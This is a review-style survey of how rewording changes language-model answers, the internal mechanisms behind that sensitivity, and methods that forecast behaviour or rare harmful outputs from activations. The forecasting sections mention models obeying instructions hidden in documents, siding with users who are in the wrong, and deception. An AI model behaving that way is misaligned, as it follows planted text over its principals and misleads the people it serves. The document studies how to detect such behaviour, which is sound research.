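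In recent results, rewording changes average accuracy much less, but grades on individual questions still change often. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions and several paraphrases of each. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, partly because changes from right to wrong offset changes from wrong to right. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and automatic checks removed those judged to change the meaning. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of pairs, so a few of the differences in grade may come from paraphrases that did change the meaning.

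Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up with more than 20 models in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*. They measured the share of a question's equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly, which they call the question's accessibility, A. A question is brittle if A lies strictly between 0 and 1, meaning the model answers some wordings correctly and others incorrectly. For the median model, 55% of questions were brittle on TruthfulQA, 37% on the MMLU exam questions, and 20% to 24% on two mathematics tests and a test of tool use. Only 6% were brittle on the very hard SimpleQA, because the models got most questions wrong however they were phrased.

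The distribution of A matters as well as its average. If a user tries k different wordings, then for one question

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

chance that all succeed = Aᵏ

Suppose one model has a 60% chance of success on each wording of every question (A = 0.6), and another always succeeds on 60% of questions (A = 1) and always fails on the rest (A = 0). Both average 60%. With five wordings, the first model succeeds at least once on 99% of questions but succeeds every time on only 8%. The second model succeeds at least once on 60% of questions and every time on the same 60%. Real models differ in this way too. On the tool-use test, GPT-5.4-Mini and the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B had nearly equal averages, but GPT-5.4-Mini was 9.6 points ahead when a model had to succeed on all five wordings and 6.8 points behind when one success was enough.

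Random sampling and rounding can also change answers, so the team compared their effect with that of rewording. Four models answered each wording five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings differed more often than repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3 8B's answers differed 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% of the time when it changed.

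The newest models are still sensitive to wording on some tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scores models on the novelty of the alien creatures they invent, and it tests five rewordings of the main prompt. Across the six versions, the mean score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus 5.5 did better with the original wording than with the alternatives, but GPT-6 Astra did better with two of the five alternatives. Each model gave only 10 responses per rewording, so some of this variation is chance. One rewording also says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which slightly changes the meaning.

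Two other tests of recent models found that rewording had little effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) detected no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models when prompts about whose interests to put first were reworded. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models accepted 262 of the rewrites. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), each of five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave both wordings the same moral verdict in at least 9 of 10 pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, and the four-model result is an average, which could hide flips in opposite directions.

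A wording that helps one model can hurt another, so a tester cannot safely assume that a wording that works well on one model will work well on the next. *PROOF* (2026) compares neutral ways of asking for the same facts in 18 model deployments, with the answer options fixed. At the extremes, the same request for a concise answer lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by 26.5 points and raised that of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B by 14.8 points.

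### Heads that name the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside 13 models when the prompt for a task is worded differently. It uses 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, a word's opposite or a product's maker. Some prompts state the task ("The capital city of Japan is"), while others only show examples of it ("England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at giving the opposites of the same set of words varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

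The team looked for the parts responsible by applying the logit lens to each attention head. This technique takes the model's final matrix, which normally produces the token scores, and applies it to the output of a single head. The highest-scoring tokens show which words the head pushes towards. On the Japan prompts, one head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes towards "cities" and "towns", the category of the answer. Other heads, called retrieval heads, push towards the answer itself, "Tokyo".

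Yang and colleagues call the first kind lexical task heads. A head counts as one for a given task and prompting style if, on at least 10% of the prompts, its top ten tokens include one from a list of words describing the task. On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. A head can serve several tasks. The same layer-16 head pushes towards "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

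The team tested whether these heads have the same function in both styles. They averaged each head's output over many prompts of one style, which keeps the task but averages out the particular answer. They then copied the averages, scaled up, into a prompt that gave no task, such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the averages came from instructions or from examples. Averages from a related task, naming the country's currency, did not have this effect. The heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task.

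The 73% figure covers only prompts that the model answered correctly and only heads whose output matches a list of words, so it would exclude heads that represent a task in some other form. Earlier research found a different set of heads that represent tasks, called function vector heads. These barely overlap with the lexical task heads, and they mostly differ between instructions and examples. The two styles therefore share some of the heads that represent tasks, and the wide range from 10% to 90% suggests that the shared heads matter much more for some tasks than for others.

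### Weak signals and competing tasks

When a prompt failed, fewer lexical task heads were active, and their outputs were smaller on average. Adding examples to a prompt, which usually improves accuracy, also strengthened these heads. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with their number or strength.

A correlation like this could come from a common cause, so Yang and colleagues intervened. They took prompts that had produced wrong answers and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This corrected some of the wrong answers, but not all. As the task signal grew, more retrieval heads contributed to the right answer, and each contributed more.

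The share repaired depends on the task. In three tasks that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is, strengthening the heads for both steps recovered 12% to 50% of the lost performance. One possible reason it did not recover more is that the heads supply only the task, while other parts of the model supply the fact, so strengthening the heads presumably cannot help if the model has not stored the fact. The model may also represent part of the task elsewhere, for example in function vector heads.

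Strengthening heads too much can also disrupt the output. The team boosted "Python" heads while the model was completing JavaScript code. A small boost changed nothing, and a moderate one made the model write Python 90% of the time. With a very large boost, the model only repeated the word "Python".

Some failures came from a second task that the prompt triggered by accident. In one prompt, the examples were "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", and the model had to continue "Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the maker, "Dodge". But Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile, so that example also fits naming the country, and the model answered "America". With ambiguous examples like this one, the heads for the maker task were weaker, and the heads for the country task stronger, than with clear examples.

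In a second experiment, the model had to pick the even number from a list of two. The examples in the prompt either made this rule clear or also fitted the rule of picking the first number. Accuracy on the even-number rule was 94% with the clear examples and 0% with the ambiguous ones, though the latter answers were arguably not wrong, since the examples supported another reading. The two kinds of prompt also differ in more than phrasing, so the experiment shows how a prompt can set off a competing task, but not how often ordinary paraphrases do so.

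### One extra word

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a much smaller change, adding one irrelevant word to the end of a question. The researchers used 900 questions, 300 each from ARC-Easy (a school science test), GSM8K (mathematics word problems) and MMLU. The added word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting, with three levels of insult. Seven models had to answer in a single token, always choosing the most probable one. The researchers also ran a check in which the models could answer freely.

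The table shows the effect of a random word. The changes are relative, so Gemma 2 2B's 35.7% fall is a drop from 24.4% to 15.7%, or 8.7 percentage points.

| Model | One-token accuracy, no added word | Relative change with random word | Free-answer accuracy, no added word | Relative change with random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7% | −6.9% | 76.2% | −2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | −22.3% | 79.4% | −2.2% |
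| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9% | −10.2% | 38.2% | −10.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7% | −12.6% | 39.1% | −2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0% | −25.0% | 30.8% | −1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4% | −35.7% | 13.3% | −17.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1% | −10.0% | 18.0% | −0.9% |

With one-token answers, the fall was statistically significant in every model except Llama 3.2 1B. When the models could answer freely, most of the effect disappeared. Across the seven models and five kinds of word, only 4 of the 35 changes were significant, two in Gemini 2.5 Flash and two in Qwen2.5 7B.

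The small models answered few questions correctly to begin with, so small changes in accuracy look large in relative terms. A polite word raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on the mathematics problems by 81%, but only from 2.7% to 4.8%.

In four of the seven models, stronger insults lowered accuracy more. But random words lowered accuracy more than mild insults in six of the seven, so much of the effect seems to come from adding any irrelevant word. Its position also mattered. A strong insult lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 20.5% at the end of the question and by 1.8% in the middle. The word may do most harm to this model when it comes just before the single token that has to be the answer.

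The team built an attribution graph for each version of a question in three small open models, then measured how much each feature's activation varied between versions. They called the quarter of features that varied least core nodes and the quarter that varied most variant nodes. On the science questions, a strong insult lowered the mean activation of core nodes from 0.280 to 0.172 and raised that of variant nodes from 0.051 to 0.134. The mean influence of core nodes on the answer fell from 3.40 to 2.58, while that of variant nodes rose from 0.86 to 1.46.

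Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added word diverts computation from stable reasoning to features sensitive to wording. Their evidence is weak. The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation), never exceeded 0.11 in either direction, so the activations with and without the extra word overlapped almost completely. Variant nodes are also defined as those whose activation changes, and many of the most active ones matched the added word, such as a feature for "banana".

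Influence is a better test because the researchers did not use it to choose the nodes, but the results were mixed. On MMLU, random words reduced accuracy in all seven models, but variant nodes did not gain influence. The researchers have not yet switched off the variant features to see whether the right answers return, and propose such interventions for future work.

### How small differences grow or fade across layers

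Rewording changes the token vectors at the bottom of the model, and the difference then has to pass through every layer before it can affect the answer. Two quantities determine how much it matters at a given layer. One is Δh, the difference between the residual streams of the two prompts. The other is the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the log probability of an answer changes as the stream changes. For small differences,

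change in log probability ≈ g · Δh ≤ |g| × |Δh|

where the bars mean the length of a vector. If |g| is 0.5 and |Δh| is 10, the change can be as large as 5. But if the two vectors are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.02, it is only 0.1. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) tracks both lengths through the layers of 11 models. The formula explains why a large difference in activations can leave an answer untouched while a much smaller one changes it.

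When a paraphrase flips an answer, the decisive difference may appear in the late layers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses the logit lens at each layer to compare the scores of the correct and wrong answers. In its examples, the relative scores were similar for the original and reworded prompts through the early and middle layers, then diverged. For a question whose answer was "Greek", the late layers shifted towards "Greek" with the original wording, but towards "film" and "English" with two paraphrases. These examples are few and hand-picked, and the logit lens can miss differences in early layers that do not yet correspond to output words.

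*Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers* (2026) reports a similar rise with depth, using 15 pairs of texts in which one is correct and the other contains a subtle error, such as water freezing at 4°C instead of 0°C. The texts in each pair differ in meaning, so the study shows only how a small difference in the input carries through the layers, not the effect of rewording. The distance between the two averaged streams (1 minus their cosine similarity) grew at every layer but reached only 0.016 at its peak, in layer 31. Two runs can therefore differ in an important way while their streams point in almost the same direction.

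Rounding provides the smallest possible differences. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, added tiny changes to the input vectors of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B and followed them through the network. They describe three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the change disappears. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.5 gives exactly 0.5.
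- In the chaotic regime, a slightly larger change survives the rounding and then grows, sometimes more than a millionfold. Its direction hardly matters, because the growth comes mostly from rounding errors.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough to outweigh the rounding errors. How much it grows then depends on its direction.

Within a sweep of tiny changes, most steps had no effect on the final vector, and a few made it jump. Millionfold growth turns a change of 10⁻¹⁰ into one of only 10⁻⁴. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the average gap between the top two tokens' scores stayed the same to four decimal places throughout the sweep. The jumps mattered only when the team chose an input where the top two tokens were almost tied. They varied that input over a grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸ in two directions, and neighbouring points had different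 top tokens 15% to 16% of the time.

*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces how rounding in low-precision arithmetic also adds a new error at each layer, and how these errors build up until they can change the output. This differs from a single disturbance at the input, which either dies out or grows.

Small differences can also grow or fade from token to token over a long reply. *Chaos in reason* (2026) analyses models that write out their reasoning, and reports signs of deterministic chaos in them. One measure is the Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which two nearly identical runs separate:

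distance after t steps ≈ starting distance × e^(λt)

With λ = 0.1 per step, for example, a difference would grow a millionfold in about 138 steps, while with a negative λ it would fade. A small difference therefore has more chances to affect a long answer than a one-token answer.

Rewording a question replaces whole token vectors, so it presumably belongs in the signal-dominated regime, where the effect depends on what the change is. The effect of a phrase could therefore follow a pattern that researchers can learn, which makes rewording more promising to study than rounding errors, whose outcome near a tie is practically random.

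### A weaker signal or a different mechanism

How easy that pattern is to learn depends on whether the new wording engages the same mechanism less strongly or engages a different one.

Suppose the score of the right answer is 3s, where s is the strength of the task signal, and the best wrong answer always scores 2. The model is then right whenever s is above 2/3, so a researcher can measure s on a new wording and predict whether the model will answer correctly. If s is 0.5, the model is wrong, but multiplying s by 1.5 raises the right answer's score to 2.25 and corrects the answer.

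With a competing task, the wrong answer scores 3c, where c is the strength of the competing signal. If s is 0.9 and c is 1, the model answers wrongly, even though s is well above the old threshold. The researcher now has to measure both signals, and can correct the answer by raising s or lowering c.

If the new wording makes the model use a different mechanism, the score no longer depends on s in the same way, and measuring s may not help predict it. The researcher first has to find out which mechanism the model is using and how accurate it is. Strengthening the parts the model usually relies on may have no effect, because the answer no longer depends on them.

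For simple look-up tasks such as capitals, opposites and translations, the evidence suggests that the same mechanism operates at varying strength. The same attention heads identify the task in both prompting styles, they are weaker when the model fails, and strengthening them corrects some of those failures. But how much this helps varies widely, so the mechanism's strength cannot be the whole explanation, even for these tasks.

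Changing the task itself does seem to select a different route. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, gave the open OLMo-2 models the same animal with different instructions, such as to state its colour or whether it can fly. Copying the residual stream at the instruction's last token into a run without the instruction helped the model recover the right answer, so the model had already stored a summary of the task before it read the question. Later layers used different pathways to work out the answer, depending on that summary. The researchers also had a language model write 200 rewordings of some instructions, checked them by hand, and found that the summaries clustered by task. This suggests that most rewordings leave the model doing the same task along the same route, although similar summaries do not guarantee identical routes.

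Bigoulaeva and colleagues also found that copying the summary at two layers together helped more than the sum of the effects of copying it at each layer separately. A part can therefore look unimportant when tested alone, and strengthening only that part may fail as a repair even if it belongs to the right mechanism.

Counting does not fit neatly into either category. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B had to count a token that was repeated 10 times. It answered 14 with the original instruction, 8 with two rewordings and 10 with two others. Just before layer 26, the logit lens gave 10 for the original and for one successful rewording, and 8 for the other three. The same reading could therefore precede a right or a wrong answer. The study does not settle on a single mechanism.

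*PSF-Med* (2026) describes what looks like a more abrupt switch in MedGemma 4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. The researchers collected 158 cases in which rewording a question about a chest X-ray reversed a yes-or-no answer. One feature in layer 17 was repeatedly among those that changed most. For a question about fluid around the lungs, it was almost inactive with the original wording and strongly active with the paraphrase. A feature that switches on could reflect a new mechanism or an existing one crossing its threshold. A large change also does not by itself show that the feature caused the reversal.

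*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes one way to test whether a failure is localised or comes from sensitivity spread over many layers. For each answer that flipped, it finds the first layer at which the two prompts lead to different top tokens. It then copies activations from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time, at the token positions where the prompts differ. If this often restores the answer, the failure is localised and a targeted repair may work. If it rarely does, the sensitivity is spread over many layers.

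The circuit studies show a clearer split in grammar and name tasks, where different sentence templates can use circuits that barely overlap. It is too early to say which explanation is more common for mathematics and open-ended requests. Wording decides the outcome for at least a fifth of the problems in Faghih and colleagues' mathematics tests. The attribution graphs for such problems cover one-token answers, but models usually work through them in many tokens, and one different token early in the working changes the input to every later step.

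## Forecasting behaviour from internal activations

If the strength of a task signal determines whether a model answers correctly, a researcher could measure the signal on a new prompt and forecast whether the answer will be correct. This is useful only if the forecast is more accurate than simpler ones. Anyone can make a forecast from the prompt's text, and a developer can also use the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, which often show when it is unsure. Several studies since 2024 have scored forecasts made from activations, but not all of them compared the results with forecasts made from text or outputs alone.

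### Predicting a choice before the model makes it

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which leaves time to forecast the answer. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tried this for six behaviours in four open models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Three of the behaviours were choices in multiple-choice questions, such as whether to seek wealth. The other three, taken from free-form answers, were whether the model complies with a request it might refuse, obeys an instruction hidden in a document, or sides with a user whom other people judged to be in the wrong.

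When the team sampled 10 responses to each prompt, between 23% and 88% of prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour, produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't. So the team forecast the probability of the behaviour. They cut each response into sentences, had the model finish the response 10 times from the end of each sentence, and recorded the share of endings that showed the behaviour. In one example, a model complied with a request 70% of the time after opening with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after "Alright, so I need to". Each figure comes from 10 endings, so part of that gap could be chance.

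The forecaster is a linear probe applied to the residual stream at a middle layer, at the end of each sentence. On prompts held out from training, its estimates were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form behaviours and by 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice ones. Some of this error comes from the target, which is the share of 10 endings that show the behaviour. If the true probability is 0.5, that share differs from it by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecast would appear to be off by that much. The probe's accuracy at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not ranged from 64% to 91%, and it exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour.

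The probe easily beat random guessing and a constant forecast equal to the dataset's average, but neither baseline uses the text. Half-finished reasoning often indicates the likely outcome, so a second language model given this text might forecast just as well. The study therefore shows that the activations contain information about the outcome, but not that they contain more than the text does.

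Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe of the same design only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour has already happened. They say that this probe relies on detection features, which respond to a behaviour in text the model has already written, whereas the original probe relies on prediction features, which track what the model is likely to do later. The detection probe forecast outcomes much worse on all the behaviours, although the gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning. A detector trained on finished answers is therefore likely to give poor early warnings. The result is weaker evidence that the two sets of features are separate, because the detection probe was not trained on activations from the middle of the reasoning, and probes often do badly on unfamiliar activations.

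The forecasts were good enough to use for steering the models' behaviour. The team had a model write several candidates for its next sentence and kept the one with the best forecast from the probe. On two of the models, this changed behaviour with less damage to text quality than the usual method of adding a vector to the activations. On a third, gpt-oss-20b, it changed two behaviours that the usual method failed to change.

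### Predicting the answer's activations before the first token

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, made their forecasts earlier, after the model had read the prompt but before it had written anything. They predicted the average of the residual stream over all the answer's tokens, at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. This target is more general than a single behaviour, because any probe that works on answer activations can then run on the prediction.

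A metamodel here is a second network trained on activations from the first. He and Jiralerspong trained four versions on 500,000 prompts from real chats, with four sampled answers to each. A linear map and a small neural network predict the expected activation. The other two predict a whole distribution, because the same prompt can produce different answers. One is a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on the neural network's prediction, and the other is a flow model, which turns random noise into plausible activation vectors.

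The team scored the predictions of the expected activation by R², the share of the variation between prompts that a forecast accounts for. The linear map did best with little training data, but levelled off early. The neural network overtook it and was still improving at 500,000 prompts. New prompts helped more than extra answers to the same prompts. For the distributions, they used the energy score:

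energy score = average of |X − y| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

Here y is the activation vector of a real answer, and X and X′ are two random draws from the forecast. Lower scores are better. The first term is large when the forecast is far from the real answer. The second term rewards spread, so that a forecast is not penalised just for reflecting uncertainty.

To test transfer, He and Jiralerspong applied the same metamodels without retraining to WeirdChat, a catalogue of prompts that lead to unexpected behaviour, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The Gaussian's energy score was 0.067 on ordinary chats, 0.070 on WeirdChat and 0.103 on IFEval. It was worse on these two sets than on chats at predicting which prompts would produce the most varied answers. The rank correlation between predicted and observed variance was 0.83 on chats, 0.61 on WeirdChat and 0.68 on IFEval. It also overestimated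 the variance on all three, by about 50% on chats and IFEval and by nearly 100% on WeirdChat.

They then checked whether the forecasts preserve information about behaviour. They trained probes on real answers labelled by another language model, then applied them to the predicted activations for held-out WeirdChat prompts. This method predicted behaviour better than a probe that used the prompt's activations directly in all four groups of behaviour, which included deception and self-harm, though some of the gains were small. They had trained the metamodels for this test on other WeirdChat prompts as well as on chats, so the test does not show how well behaviour forecasts work in a new domain.

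The baseline also uses activations, so there is again no comparison with a forecast from text. Another of the team's results suggests that text might do well. They predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 from the prompt activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, almost as accurately as from each model's own activations. Most of the forecast therefore probably comes from what the prompt asks for, and relatively little from anything peculiar to the model that answers it. The average over an answer also loses the order of events, so an answer that moves from refusal to compliance could look much like one that does the reverse.

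### Checking for a known mechanism on a new input

Probes often fail on unfamiliar inputs because they pick up on features that happened to correlate with the right answer in the training data. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this when forecasting whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They used only activations that earlier experiments had shown to affect the answer.

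In one of their tasks, the model reads a price range and an item's price, and must decide whether the price falls in the range. To do this, it compares the price with the lower bound and with the upper bound, and combines the two results. Researchers can find the directions in the residual stream that hold such an intermediate result. Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, then checks a new prompt like this:

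1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the part of the stream that should hold the intermediate result.
2. Copy that part into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answers correctly, leaving everything else in those runs alone.
3. Work out what the answer to each familiar prompt should become if the copied result is a valid one.
4. Score the new prompt by how consistently the model gives those answers.

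Suppose the prices in the new prompt are in an unfamiliar currency. If the model makes the comparison anyway, the copied result should work normally in the familiar runs. If the unfamiliar symbol disrupts the comparison, the answers in step 4 will often be wrong, and the method forecasts that the model's answer to the new prompt will be wrong too.

The baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probability of its output tokens. The table gives AUROC for six of the ten changes tested, and its baseline figures use the best of four versions of the confidence score. UnlearnHP is an instruction-following task, and RAVEL tests factual knowledge.

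| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Output confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Indirect objects, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| RAVEL, new language | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| RAVEL, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, added distractor | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
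| UnlearnHP, reworded template | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. A standard probe on the last token of the prompt was less reliable. It scored 0.96 on familiar price questions but 0.63 with the new currency format. Rewording the indirect-object sentences lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

Counterfactual simulation's advantage shrinks where researchers know less about the mechanism. On familiar MMLU questions, it scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81. Exam questions on law and algebra share little beyond the multiple-choice format, so there was hardly any common mechanism to check. The method also needs many extra runs for each prompt, and the new inputs were only mildly unfamiliar, because every change left the task intact.

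The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. On the price task with a new currency format, 9 answers in 100 are wrong. A detector that flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would flag about 7 wrong and 18 right, so most of its warnings would be false alarms.

### Forecasting which rule a model will follow

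Two models can agree on every familiar input and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 very small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested and every invalid string had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for "())(", because the counts match but the third bracket has no opening bracket to close.

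All 270 models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, so their accuracy there did not show which rule they had learned. On strings like "())(", some accepted nearly everything, as a counting model would, and others rejected most of them. A third group followed an unintended rule, accepting a string if its first bracket was an opening one. This rule would fail on half of the invalid familiar strings, so these models cannot have relied on it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the models learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they trained on. As with neuron B in the toy network, no number of tests on familiar strings would have revealed it.

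To forecast the rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined where its attention heads attend at the end of a familiar string. They looked for heads whose attention separates positions where more brackets have closed than opened from all other positions. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings. But about a third of the models that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

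They then forecast the rule for models left out of the fitting. The natural baseline was the training settings, such as the number of layers, since these strongly influence which rule a model learns:

| Forecast based on | AUROC, random held-out models | AUROC, models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
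| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When new models were trained with familiar settings, those settings alone gave the best forecast of their behaviour. Forecasts based on unfamiliar settings were little better than chance, but attention patterns still helped.

The heads used to forecast behaviour did not always cause it. Li and colleagues replaced each head's attention with equal attention to every earlier token. This made models with one type of nesting head worse at rejecting badly nested strings, as expected, but it made models with another type better, so those heads had been hindering the behaviour they were used to predict. In a second experiment, on 79 models that turn English statements into questions, the predictive heads had almost no effect on the outcome.

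This can be reconciled with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features make the most reliable forecasts, because the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many models trained on the same data. In such a group, a side effect of learning a rule can show which models learned it, just as a symptom can identify a disease. Huang and colleagues forecast one model's answers to different prompts, where a side effect and the mechanism have more chances to occur without each other. A developer with one large model is in Huang and colleagues' situation, with no group of similar models to compare it with.

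Sun's comparison of circuits for different types of addition problem is another attempt to forecast behaviour from mechanisms. Sun generalised it into a measure called circuit stability, the average rank correlation between the connection scores for two randomly chosen types of a problem. A model counts as stable if the average exceeds some threshold. Sun also compared circuits for logical expressions with and without brackets in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Brackets don't change the value of an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, such as "not (True)", so a competent model should handle both forms the same way. However, the circuits differed significantly, and adding brackets lowered accuracy by 40% and often flipped the model's answer.

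When problems also include "and", brackets can change the meaning, so it is appropriate to use different circuits for problems with and without brackets. phi-1.5 did this, and its accuracy was about the same on both. Low stability is therefore a warning only if we already know that two types of problem should be handled the same way. That is easy to know in logic, but hard for most requests to a chatbot. As with addition, Sun did not score any forecasts, so these results are weaker evidence of predictive value than Huang and colleagues' are.

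### Estimating the probability of a rare output

A model that does something harmful once in a million prompts will almost certainly not do it in a test of 1,000. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether activations on ordinary prompts can be used to estimate the probability of such rare events. They gave models with one, two and four layers random text of eight types, such as Python code or Spanish words. They counted an event when a particular token became the model's top choice, and chose tokens for which the true probability of this was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities by running the models about 4.3 billion times, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

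Their main method using activations splits each final activation vector into two parts, a and b, and assumes that they vary independently. Suppose a and b are single numbers that each follow a standard bell curve, and the model produces the rare token if a + b exceeds 6. This happens on about 11 prompts in a million, so a sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no cases. But each of the 1,000 values of a can be paired with each of the 1,000 values of b, which makes a million combinations. On average, about 11 of these exceed 6, so the method gives roughly the right answer even when no prompt in the sample produces the token.

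The estimate can be badly wrong if a and b are not independent. Wu and Hilton choose the two parts to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. Suppose b equals a or −a with equal chance. The correlation is zero, and the combinations still give an estimate of 11 in a million. But a + b is either 2a or 0, so it exceeds 6 whenever b = a and a exceeds 3. That happens on about 675 prompts in a million, 60 times the estimate.

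The alternative is to search for inputs that trigger the token. Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution that makes the event more common and corrects for the change in distribution. If a prompt is 1,000 times as common in the new distribution as in the original, each success on it counts as a thousandth of a success. Wu and Hilton tried one version that treats each token of the prompt separately and another that changes the prompt step by step in a guided random walk.

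The score for an estimate q of the true probability p is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The table shows the average scores over the eight types of text. The constant in the table is the best single guess for all the tokens, and represents what ordinary sampling could achieve.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
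|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the gap between scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Input search, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Input search, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Recombining activations did better than a constant guess, but worse than searching for inputs at every model size. Its advantage over the constant guess was smaller in the four-layer model than in the one-layer model. It also stopped improving when Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, which suggests that the independence assumption is the problem.

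They still consider activation methods promising, because a search works only if it finds a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambling function designed to be practically impossible to reverse. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, yet the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

Parulekar and Liu (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026) found that this weakness already matters in practice. For the rarest tokens, input searches often found no trigger and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring had hidden this because it adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown in real applications. Parulekar and Liu also found that recombined activations tend to overestimate rare events.

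The paper's own method replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones. It scores each of a set of activation vectors by how close the rare token comes to ranking first among the model's possible outputs. It drops the low-scoring vectors, copies the rest, and makes small random changes to the copies while keeping them typical of ordinary activations. Then it raises the score threshold and repeats the process until the rare token ranks first. If a tenth of the vectors pass at each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

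When overestimates and underestimates were weighted about equally, the new method did better than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well in the two-layer one. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might therefore prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate. Both methods start from activations on ordinary prompts, though, so neither provides information about a part of the model that was inactive on all those prompts.

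### Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

It is also possible to extrapolate from output probabilities, without activations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the probability that each test query leads to a harmful answer, even if the model refuses nearly every time. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 looks safe if a tester tries it once, but its probability gives evidence about what a larger set of queries might contain.

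The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries n increases. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k)

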